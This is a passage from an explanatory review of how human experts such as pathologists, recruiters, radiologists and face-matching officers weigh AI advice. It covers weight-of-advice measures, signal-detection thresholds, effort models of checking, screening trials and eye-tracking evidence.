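The usual measure of the pull is the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

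weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at 40 and 1 if she adopted the AI's figure. If she moved away from the advice, to 30, it would be −0.5. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same.

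A high weight doesn't have to mean anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. People may move towards a number because they think it is informative, and how far they should move depends on how accurate it is compared with their own estimate. In the studies that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who received an algorithm's cancer-risk estimates moved about 54 per cent of the way. To isolate anchoring, an experiment would need to show people a number they know is worthless. Among the face-matching studies, Fysh and Bindemann's first experiment comes closest, because the students tried to ignore the labels but still moved towards them.

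### Pathologists and the AI's percentage

More than half of the pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment had over 15 years' experience. They made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown, both with and without AI. The AI estimates came from a real detection model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. Along with the AI's percentage, the screen showed the cells it had detected and examples to explain its reasoning, any of which could have influenced the experts.

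The 7 per cent rate for correct assessments that the AI overturned comes from 38 of the 560 aided estimates. In another 29, an expert's wrong first answer became right after correct AI advice. By this count the AI appears to have done slightly more harm than good, yet the average error of the estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both can be true because Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. If the true share is 30 per cent, an expert who moves from 27 to 24 goes from right to wrong, while one who moves from 80 to 40 is much closer to the truth but doesn't change the count, because both estimates are above 25.

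If a pathologist overestimates the tumour cells in a sample that falls below that cut-off, a genetic test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

Signal detection theory can also describe these changes of mind. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats correct advice as the signal. A hit means taking correct advice when one's own answer was wrong, and a false alarm means taking wrong advice when one's own answer was right. A negative criterion (c) means a general readiness to accept advice, whether right or wrong. An expert might therefore be good at judging tissue but poor at judging when to take the AI's advice.

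The pathologists seemed to have some of that second skill. Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to measure how much each aided estimate depended on the expert's first estimate and on the AI's. Overall, the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts gave poor advice less weight but did not ignore it.

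These weights may overstate the AI's influence, because no group read the images twice without AI. An expert's second reading would tend to fall near the AI's figure even if she never saw it, since both depend on the same tissue. Suppose her two readings and the AI's estimate each equal the true percentage plus a random error, and the variance of these errors is a quarter of the variance in the true percentage between images. A regression would then give the AI a weight of 0.44 even if it had no influence on her. The weight would be about 0.76 for images where the AI was closer to the truth than her first reading, and about 0.17 where it was further away.

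Real errors are not this simple, and an expert who misjudges an image once may well misjudge it the same way again. The example doesn't rule out an influence from the AI, and the observed weight of 0.30 for poor advice is higher than the 0.17 the example predicts. But rereading the images could account for most of the apparent anchoring and most of the apparent skill at spotting good advice. A control group that repeated the task without AI would show how much rereading contributes.

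Rosbach and colleagues also used a variant of the weight of advice, which divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and her remaining distance from the AI's estimate. It averaged 0.51. The variant always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish moves toward the AI's estimate from moves away from it. The pathologist who moved from 40 to 30 when the AI estimated 60 would score 0.25, as if she had partly followed the advice.

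On this measure, experts with more years of experience relied on the AI less, by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it slightly less. Greater confidence in the aided estimates went with greater reliance, and Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as reassurance leading experts to follow the AI. But experts may equally have felt more confident because the AI's figure agreed with theirs.

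Under the countdown, the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI overturned correct assessments 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. When it did, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance.

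Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI to reduce their mental load. But the rereading problem applies here too. Unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown. If the first readings were noisier, the regression would give them less weight and the AI more, even if the experts treated the AI's advice as before.

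## The view that labels reduce the effort experts spend

An officer who has seen thousands of correct green signs may only glance at the faces, because looking closely has hardly ever changed her decision. On the effort view, her glancing may be a deliberate choice or a habit.

Even an inconspicuous label can reduce effort, since a small grey "same" would save the officer as much trouble as a large green one. The effort view also differs from anchoring and from a lowered threshold, because an expert who makes less effort never gathers all the evidence, though she may judge the little she has seen perfectly well.

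### When a check is worth making

Suppose the label is wrong with probability *p*, and examining the evidence reveals the error with probability *r*. If an undetected error costs *L* and the examination takes effort *e*, then it is worth examining the evidence when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *e*

If the error rate (*p*) is 2 per cent and the chance of catching an error (*r*) is 70 per cent, *p* × *r* is 0.014. Checking is then worthwhile only if missing an error is more than about 71 times as bad as the effort of checking. If an officer needs ten seconds to compare two faces properly, letting an impostor through has to be worse than losing about 12 minutes of work. But if only 20 in 10,000 travellers with a green sign are impostors and the officer would spot 80 per cent of them, the multiple rises to 625, which is equivalent to losing about an hour and three-quarters of work.

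Experts therefore check a more reliable machine less. If the error rate in the first example falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a check is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is at least 286 times the effort of checking. As a result, a better machine can lead to worse results. Suppose the harm from an error is 100 times the effort. With a 2 per cent error rate, the officer checks, catches 70 per cent of the errors and lets 0.6 per cent through. With a 1 per cent error rate, she stops checking and lets the full 1 per cent through. She is still better off, because the effort she saves outweighs the harm from the extra impostors who get through.

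That assumes she bears the whole loss from an error. If she bears only a tenth of it, she will not check even at the 2 per cent error rate, although her employer would want her to. The employer could increase her share of the loss, or plant cases with labels it knows are wrong so that she sees errors more often.

The formula also leaves out the harm that checking can do. If the officer wrongly stops 1 in 100 of the honest travellers she examines, at a 2 per cent error rate nearly 1 in 100 checks needlessly delays a traveller, while 1.4 in 100 catch an impostor.

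Few experts could put numbers on any of this for a particular case. They are more likely to gradually start checking less, as in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. This habit may persist after the stakes or the machine have changed, whereas an expert who calculated how much to check would adjust as soon as she knew of the change.

### Can better advice make decisions worse?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* builds a formal model on the same idea. A recruiter can accept the machine's assessment of a candidate or spend a fixed amount of effort to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 and that effort counts as a loss of 0.1, she investigates only when the machine leaves more than a 10 per cent chance of error. She makes no mistakes with a useless machine, because she always investigates, and none with a perfect one. With any machine in between, she sometimes accepts a wrong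 answer.

The result depends on the assumption that investigating takes the same effort however small the remaining doubt. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) instead model people who choose how closely to look, with effort that depends on how much uncertainty they remove, so a small doubt takes little effort to resolve. They prove that if only two answers are possible, such as "same person" and "different people", AI advice can't make a rational person's decisions worse on average, even if she then looks less closely.

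When there are three possible answers, advice can lead an expert to skip information that would have improved the decision. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient. There is a 30 per cent chance that the patient is at low risk and would benefit slightly, a 60 per cent chance that treatment would do harm, and a 10 per cent chance that the illness is severe and treatment would help a lot. Without advice, the doctor gathers diagnostic information before deciding. With advice, she may feel confident enough to decide without it. Chen and colleagues measure the quality of the decision without subtracting the doctor's effort, partly because the decision maker often bears that burden privately.

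Dell'Acqua's assumption seems to fit search tasks better. A radiologist who is 99 per cent sure that a mammogram is clear still has to look over the whole image to rule out a cancer. Comparing two faces may be closer to Chen and colleagues' model, since the officer can take a quick look and continue only if something seems wrong.

### Recruiters with better and worse machines

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

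Each recruiter worked either without AI or with one of three systems, which were right about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or all of the time. Recruiters with AI were told how accurate their system was. Recruiters had to click buttons to see the details of each application, so the number of clicks shows how much of the evidence they opened. The main analysis covers the last 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table's figures for each system are the averages for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimates of that system's effect.

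| | No AI | 75 per cent AI | 85 per cent AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Dell'Acqua concludes that high-quality AI made recruiters less attentive. They spent much less time with the 85 per cent system than with the 75 per cent one. But they spent only 1.4 seconds less with the 85 per cent system than when working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they opened just as much of the evidence. The clearest effect is that the weaker system made recruiters spend half as long again on each application.

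Recruiters don't seem to have spent the extra ten seconds gathering evidence, since the number of clicks barely changed. They may have spent the time thinking about applications where they and the AI disagreed, which would happen more often with a system that was wrong a quarter of the time. The decision view predicts this kind of delay.

Saving effort also does not easily explain how the recruiters with the perfect system behaved. They knew it was right more than 99 per cent of the time, yet they opened as much evidence as recruiters without AI and overruled about 15 per cent of its recommendations. They may have had little reason to hurry, because Dell'Acqua hired them for an hour at their usual rate, with a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

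The evidence that the better system led to worse decisions is also weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance. A larger difference appears only on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, and its statistical significance is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). In Dell'Acqua's working paper, recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with none, though not reliably so. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence* that says they made worse decisions.

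Recruiters could have got about 85 per cent of the decisions right by always following the 85 per cent system. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that for every 100 applications, they made about 18 errors by overruling a right recommendation and 7 by following a wrong one. With the 75 per cent system, the figures were about 23 and 1. Distrust seems to have led them to follow fewer wrong recommendations but also to reject more right ones. The comparison is inexact because the two systems made mistakes on different applications.

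### Do radiologists work less with AI?

Experiments with radiologists give little support to the view that labels generally reduce effort. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists worked remotely, as many do in their jobs, and had no time limit. The software recorded how long they spent on each patient and what they clicked.

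The radiologists' own probabilities moved 18 per cent closer to the AI's when they could see its estimates, so they were clearly using the AI. But they took about 4 per cent longer. At an average of 2.8 minutes per patient, that is about seven seconds, and they may have needed that long just to read the AI's estimates. So the time they spent on the X-ray itself could have stayed the same or fallen a little. Reading times did not fall in the eye-tracking studies of radiologists either.

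Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a chance to win 120 dollars, with better odds for more accurate answers, and found that this made no significant difference to how the AI affected them. If the radiologists had been saving effort, the reward should have made them check more and changed the AI's effects. But they may already have been doing their best, or the reward may have been too small to matter.

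An unchanged average could also hide a shift of effort from some cases to others. On the calculation above, people should put in less effort when the AI is confident and more when it isn't. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found the first half of this pattern in an online fact-checking experiment, where participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. But participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, so their lower effort did not mean they deferred too much. The best policy in that study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones along with its prediction. Reading X-rays is a very different task from online fact-checking, and people with a professional duty to the patient may not behave the same way.

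### Faster reading in a Swedish study

One study of radiologists did find a large time saving. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 old screening mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists shared the first reading, a third did the second, and two of the three then discussed any examination that either reader had flagged. They read all the mammograms without AI, then read them again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system that showed a score and marked suspicious areas.

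| | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Average time for a double reading | – | 21 s | 13 s |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report that AI reduced sensitivity by 7 per cent and increased specificity by 28 per cent, in relative terms. In percentage points, sensitivity fell by 6 and specificity rose by 19, so the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers and recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

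With AI, the radiologists got better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Careless reading should have made them worse at this, so the cancers they missed don't show that they were rushing. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, and c rose from about −0.2 to 0.2, meaning that they wanted more evidence before they recalled a woman. The AI was stricter still, flagging 69 per cent of the cancers and only 4 per cent of the healthy women, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that it nudged the radiologists towards its own balance of errors. The radiologists may still have searched less thoroughly, if the AI's information more than made up for what they overlooked.

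The individual readings also suggest that readers changed their threshold for flagging a mammogram. In the session with AI, they withdrew a flag 168 times and added one only six times. In 161 of the 168 cases, they had first rated the mammogram 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and they very rarely changed their minds about a 4 or a 5. About two-thirds of the withdrawn flags were on healthy women.

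The eight-second saving is hard to interpret because the session without AI always came first. By the second session, the radiologists had already seen every image and had more practice with the task. They also flagged fewer examinations, and deciding not to flag may be quicker. They timed themselves with a stopwatch, and two of the three were co-authors who knew what the study was testing. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reading took longer with AI (72 seconds, compared with 63 without it), and can only speculate about why they found the opposite.

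The study also compared the radiologists with the original screeners, who had found far fewer of the cancers but raised far fewer false alarms. Nobody had told the study's radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised and became readier to recall women. The comparison is loose, since the original screeners were different people and could see biopsy histories and any symptoms the women had reported. But if that explanation is right, the study probably understates how much effort AI could save in ordinary screening, because a radiologist has much less reason to search an unmarked image when fewer than one in 100 women have cancer than when half do.

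### Labels that are hard to check

The effort of checking depends on the label as well as the case. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in a moment, but to check that an unmarked mammogram is clear she has to search all of it. If one unmarked mammogram in 1,000 contains a cancer, and a careful search finds 40 per cent of these, she would have to search 2,500 unmarked mammograms to find one cancer. At 20 seconds each, that would take nearly 14 hours. A tired radiologist who hasn't found a cancer in an unmarked image for months might decide that the search isn't worth the time. The effort view therefore predicts more errors from missing marks than from wrong ones. Labels on pairs of faces should not show this imbalance, because checking "same" takes the same comparison as checking "different".

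The most direct evidence on the effort of correcting a label comes from the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. But that work came after they had the chance to notice the error, so the result may reflect reluctance to fix mistakes as much as reluctance to look for them.

Sánchez suggests that the difficulty of checking may explain why AI has helped doctors more with some tasks than with others. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, software that marked possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. The time doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel, did not change, so they can't have been cutting their examinations short. In another trial, 50 physicians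 worked through complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74 per cent, and the model alone scored 92 per cent.

A doctor can check a marked growth by looking at it, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as an untested hypothesis, and the two trials differ in many other ways. People also don't always accept what they can't easily check, since the physicians would have scored far higher if they had simply adopted the model's answers. The formula for checking can't predict this, because it covers only whether an expert examines the evidence. An expert who doesn't think checking is worth the effort can either follow the label or ignore it.

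Making a label easier to understand does not necessarily make the evidence easier to check. In an extension of their model, Chen and colleagues show that decisions can get worse when AI advice takes less effort to interpret. An interface that puts the relevant records or images next to the label would more directly reduce the effort of checking the evidence.

### When the label is gone

If experts get used to searching less when they use AI, they might keep searching less without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced detection software. Sánchez reports that they compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

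In patients examined without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4 per cent) before the software was available and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and an association remained after adjustment for other factors. But the study did not assign patients or periods at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed to the fall. Sánchez found no other study that tested directly for a loss of unaided skill.

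Even if the software caused the fall in detection, the endoscopists may have been just as able to recognise an adenoma but less thorough in looking for one, after months in which the software had helped with the search. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but three months of data are too few to show whether detection recovered.

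## The view that following labels is mostly good use of information

If an officer knows that a label is right three times out of four, she would be foolish to ignore it. Her own comparison of two strangers' faces may be no more accurate, so the label is a useful second opinion. She will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, just as a doctor who trusts a good laboratory test will sometimes act on a false result. Counting only those errors leaves out the cases the label helped her get right.

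According to the information view, a label's influence is mostly useful even if experts don't use labels perfectly, and experts may lose more by ignoring correct labels than by following wrong ones. Whether this is true depends on how much a label should change an expert's assessment.

### How far a label should move a judge

A judge who wants as many correct answers as possible should need less resemblance to say "same" after a "same" label than after a "different" one. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, give the rule for setting the two thresholds, which comes from a 1985 model by Robinson and Sorkin. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule is

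β = P(different people | label) ÷ P(same person | label)

Here β is how strong the evidence from the faces must be before she says "same". If β is 3, she says "same" only when a matching pair is at least three times as likely as a mismatched pair to give her the impression she has. The criterion c is the natural logarithm of β divided by d′, which measures her ability to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

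Suppose that half of all pairs match, the label is right 75 per cent of the time and its errors are unrelated to hers. After a "same" label, the odds of a match are 3 to 1, so β is 1/3. After a "different" label, β is 3. The thresholds are therefore

c after "same" = −ln(3) ÷ d′

c after "different" = +ln(3) ÷ d′

and the distance between them is 2 × ln(3) ÷ d′. Since ln(3) is about 1.1, a judge with a d′ of 1.1 should keep her thresholds about 2.0 apart. A judge who is better at comparing faces should move less, because she has less need of the label.

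The table compares four hypothetical judges who all have a d′ of 1.1 and differ only in how much the label influences them.

| Distance between thresholds | Correct when label is right | Correct when label is wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the label) | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| 2.0 (ideal) | 94% | 33% | 79% |
| Unlimited (always follows the label) | 100% | 0% | 75% |

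The ideal judge gets as much information from the faces as the judge who ignores the label, but she is right on only a third of the wrongly labelled pairs. An experimenter who looked only at those pairs might conclude that she has severe automation bias, even though no other choice of thresholds would give her more correct answers overall. A large drop in accuracy on wrong labels therefore can't by itself show that someone relies on labels too much.

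Fysh and Bindemann's students shifted their thresholds much less than the ideal. When the system gave a definite answer, it was right 75 per cent of the time, and its errors were unrelated to how hard each pair was. With a d′ of about 1.1, the students should have kept their thresholds about 2.0 apart. Their thresholds were 0.26 apart when they were told to ignore the labels and 0.60 apart when they were told to check them. We would expect a gap of 0.60 from people who thought the labels were right only about 58 per cent of the time.

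The students who moved 0.26 were following instructions, if imperfectly, so the ideal is hardly a fair standard for them. The others knew only that most labels were right. They may also have had reason to doubt the system, because most of its "different" labels were wrong. Of the 210 pairs, 195 matched, and the system wrongly labeled 39 of these "different". It correctly gave that label to nine of the 15 mismatched pairs. The rarity of mismatches leaves the ideal distance at about 2.0, because it lowers both thresholds by the same amount. But a student who noticed how often "different" was wrong might well have lost confidence in the labels altogether.

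When a label carries no information, the ideal distance is zero. Howard and colleagues' labels were right exactly half the time, but their volunteers still moved by 0.22. This is the clearest case of influence without benefit, although nobody had told the volunteers that the labels were uninformative. Someone with the same d′ who believed the labels were right 54 per cent of the time would have moved about as far. The students who tried to ignore useful labels moved nearly the same distance, which suggests that a small part of the influence does not depend on how informative the label is.

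### People who overrule a better system

Uncertainty about the system can't explain all of the shortfall. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in which 113 adults recruited at an Australian university judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants knew the aid was right 93 per cent of the time and learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

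With the aid, participants' accuracy rose from about 84 per cent to about 90 per cent, still below the aid's own accuracy of 93 per cent. Their thresholds moved 1.26 to 1.33 apart, roughly half the ideal distance. They did not use the aid any better in an experiment where they gained or lost points for each answer, or when the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found the same kind of underuse with faces. In five experiments, 608 lay participants recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 pairs. For the second set, most participants also saw a label such as "Computer says: same", while a control group saw that the computer was offline. The researchers based the labels on a real face-recognition network. It made no mistakes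 on these photographs, so they added some, mostly on the pairs where it had come closest to making one.

| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy known | 98% | 75% | 83% |
| Accuracy known, similarity score added | 98% | 76% | 87% |
| Accuracy known | 93% | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy known | 55% | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy not known | 93% | 74% | 81% |
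| Accuracy not known | 55% | 76% | 75% |
| Errors only on pairs that people find easy | 90% | 75% | 83% |
| Errors only on pairs that people find hard | 90% | 77% | 83% |

The control groups hardly changed, so practice does not explain the gains. Every accurate system helped people, and every group would have done better on average by copying the system's labels. In the experiment in the first row, the system made two errors in 84 pairs and the people using it made about 14. At most two of their errors can have come from following a wrong label, so at least about 12 came from overruling a correct one.

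The results for the 55 per cent system also support the information view. Its labels were barely better than chance, and they did not reliably change people's accuracy, even when the instructions said only that the system would be right on "most" trials. Participants apparently worked out that the system wasn't worth following. They were much worse at recognising when a good system had made a mistake. In the first experiment, their accuracy on pairs with wrong labels fell by 5 percentage points for matching faces and 15 for mismatched ones, though only four pairs were ever labelled wrongly.

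Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed these results by comparing them with several models of how a person might combine her own answer with a machine's. Participants' performance was closest to what the least efficient models predicted.

Experiments with simulated errors may understate how much accuracy people lose by overruling a modern system. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners the real output of a system that was right about all 160 pairs of faces in the test. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 100 per cent, but no participant did.

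Some people use such systems well. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which 160 lay participants had help from a system that they knew to be 95 per cent accurate. Their average accuracy rose from 82 to 91 per cent, and 15 of them got everything right. But before they began, participants expected, on average, to get only 81.5 per cent right with the system's help. Most seem to have expected to do worse than the system, yet they did not plan simply to follow it.

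Participants may have felt that the researchers didn't want them to copy the system's answers. Carragher and Hancock paid their participants a fixed £2.50 and told them to give their own decision and correct the system when they thought it was wrong. A person who takes that instruction seriously will sometimes overrule a correct label. Border officers have similar instructions and much more at stake, but they also see the same system perform well every day, which could make them trust it more. These experiments can't show which influence would be stronger.

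### Radiologists who underuse AI and still gain nothing

Professional radiologists also underuse advice. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The experiment measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

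The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Performance also improved for radiologists who were unsure of their own reading and worsened for those who were confident. The harm is a problem for the view that following labels is mostly good use of information, because a person who used the predictions correctly would do at least as well with them as without them.

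Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes by the radiologists. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call "automation neglect", and they treated the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on it makes a radiologist 75 per cent sure that the patient has it. The AI also gives 75 per cent. If she treats this as separate evidence, she multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 3 to 1 and becomes 90 per cent sure. But if the AI has only responded to the same shadow, she should remain at 75 per cent. Even giving the AI half the weight of her own reading would then make her 84 per cent sure, which is still too high.

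According to Agarwal and colleagues' model, neglect alone would not make AI advice harmful. A radiologist who gave the advice too little weight would still benefit from it, though less than she could. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Training radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the neglect but could make the double counting worse.

Face matching carries the same risk. Carragher and Hancock found that people tend to struggle with the pairs that were difficult for their network. This tendency was stronger for pairs showing the same person than for pairs showing different people. When an officer and a machine agree about a difficult pair, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were unrelated.

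Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists did better when they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they often failed to combine it properly with the AI's prediction. The researchers calculate that it would be best to assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

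Neglect of AI advice also occurs outside radiology. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process) (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, participants gave the AI too little weight. The paper cites research in which AI helped less able participants most, while the benefit to people of equal ability depended on how accurately they judged their own ability. People who overestimate their own accuracy will see less reason to revise their assessment.

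The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study seem to have relied more on their AI, even though it was often badly wrong. But the comparison is rough because the two experiments measured reliance differently.

### A screening trial and a break-even point

The most favourable evidence from practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists could also see the score and marks on suspicious areas. Screening with AI found more cancers with far fewer readings, and the rate of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds was no higher.

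These are the results that matter most to a health service deciding whether to adopt the system, but they are little evidence of whether the radiologists still formed their own opinions. The trial changed several things at once, including the number of readers and the information they saw, and it did not record what the same radiologist would have concluded about the same mammogram without the label.

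Radiologists who catch some of the cancers that software misses could detect the same number of cancers overall as radiologists who catch none of them. Suppose software flags 90 out of 100 cancers. In one clinic, the radiologists recall 80 of those 90 women and find five of the ten cancers that the software missed. In another, they recall 85 of the 90 and find none of the missed cancers, so both clinics detect 85 cancers.

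The arithmetic of a whole programme strongly favours following a good label. Suppose the software finds 90 per cent of cancers, and its silence makes readers 32 percentage points less likely to find the rest. Out of 1,000 cancers, it misses 100, and readers find 32 fewer of these than they would have found alone. To make up for that, they need to find 32 more of the 900 that the software flags:

required gain = 32 × 0.10 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 3.6 percentage points

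Any larger improvement on the flagged cancers means the programme detects more cancers overall. If the software found only 75 per cent of cancers, the required improvement would be nearly 11 points. The calculation leaves out false alarms and treats all cancers as equally important, although some grow much faster than others.

### When the human is there to catch errors

Average gains don't resolve the concern if the institution keeps a human in the process to catch the machine's errors. In the break-even example, the programme detects as many cancers as before, but readers find only 28 of the 100 cancers the software missed, when they would have found 60 on their own. A hospital that bought the software expecting radiologists to catch its misses has much less protection than it thinks.

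Greater trust can widen this gap. In the experiment with the 95 per cent system, participants who said they trusted it improved more than those who did not, but they were also worse at correcting it. On the two pairs the system got wrong, those who trusted it averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Without the system's label, both groups had scored about 1.55 on comparable pairs.

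Carragher and Hancock expected people to outperform a system that erred only on easy pairs, since they could correct those errors and follow the system on everything else. Unaided, people judged these pairs correctly about 96 per cent of the time on average, and at least 89 per cent of the time on each pair. Yet their accuracy fell when the label was wrong, and people using the system did worse than the system alone. A rough calculation suggests that even an ideal judge would have made many of the same errors. If she had the participants' average sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.6) and moved her threshold as far as a 90 per cent accurate label warrants, she would get only about 60 per cent of those easy pairs right, but she would gain more correct answers on the other pairs than she lost on these.

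The conflict is much sharper at a border, where nearly every label is right. Suppose the officer who sees 10,000 travellers with green signs, 20 of them impostors, has a d′ of 2. If she counts missing an impostor as just as bad as delaying an honest traveller, she makes the most correct decisions with a threshold that lets almost everyone through, but she catches less than 2 per cent of the impostors. With an unbiased threshold (c = 0), she would catch 84 per cent of them but also stop 16 per cent of the honest travellers. The unbiased threshold becomes the better of the two once missing an impostor is about 96 times as bad as delaying an honest traveller. It is the best possible threshold at 499 times as bad, because there are 499 honest travellers for every impostor.

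Whether someone checking faces for impostors should follow the AI's label depends on how much worse it is to miss an impostor than to raise a false alarm. Her employer has to tell her this, because she can't work it out from the faces or the label's accuracy. If her employer praises her for agreeing with a reliable machine, or measures her by how quickly the queue moves, following the label is a sensible response to what her employer seems to want.

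Another option is to stop asking the expert to weigh the AI's label. Carragher and Hancock discuss "fusion", in which a person and an algorithm judge the faces separately and a formula averages their answers. In earlier research, this was sometimes more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone. The formula can weight each answer by past accuracy, which people find hard to do themselves. They add that the person would still need a way to flag an outrageous error by the algorithm, since averaging could hide the person's objection.

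## Do experts look at the evidence less? Eye-tracking results

An officer who always agrees with the green sign may be comparing the faces carefully and then deferring to the machine, or she may hardly be looking at them. Her answers would be the same either way, but an eye tracker can help tell the difference. It shines infrared light on the eyes, films the reflection and calculates where on the screen the person is looking. Neither Fysh and Bindemann nor Howard and colleagues recorded eye movements in their face-matching experiments, so the best evidence comes from medicine, mostly from radiologists reading scans.

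### What gaze can and cannot show

A fixation lasts at least about a tenth of a second. Researchers use an expert's fixations to calculate how long she looked at a region, how soon she first looked at it and how much of the image she covered.

Measured coverage depends on how far from the centre of gaze researchers assume a person can spot the target. In *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe one study that put this useful radius at 3.5 degrees of visual angle for lung nodules (small round growths) and another in which detection fell by half at 5 degrees. A circle with a radius of 3.5 degrees has nearly twice the area of one with a radius of 2.5, so the choice of radius could almost double a radiologist's measured coverage. Wu and Wolfe therefore urge caution about absolute figures, but they consider it reasonable to compare coverage between two conditions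 unless the useful radius might differ between them.

Experts tend to look at less of an image than novices do because they know where a target is unlikely to be, so lower coverage doesn't necessarily mean a worse search. In one study of lung scans, radiologists searched an average of 26 per cent of the lung tissue, but that part contained 75 per cent of the nodules.

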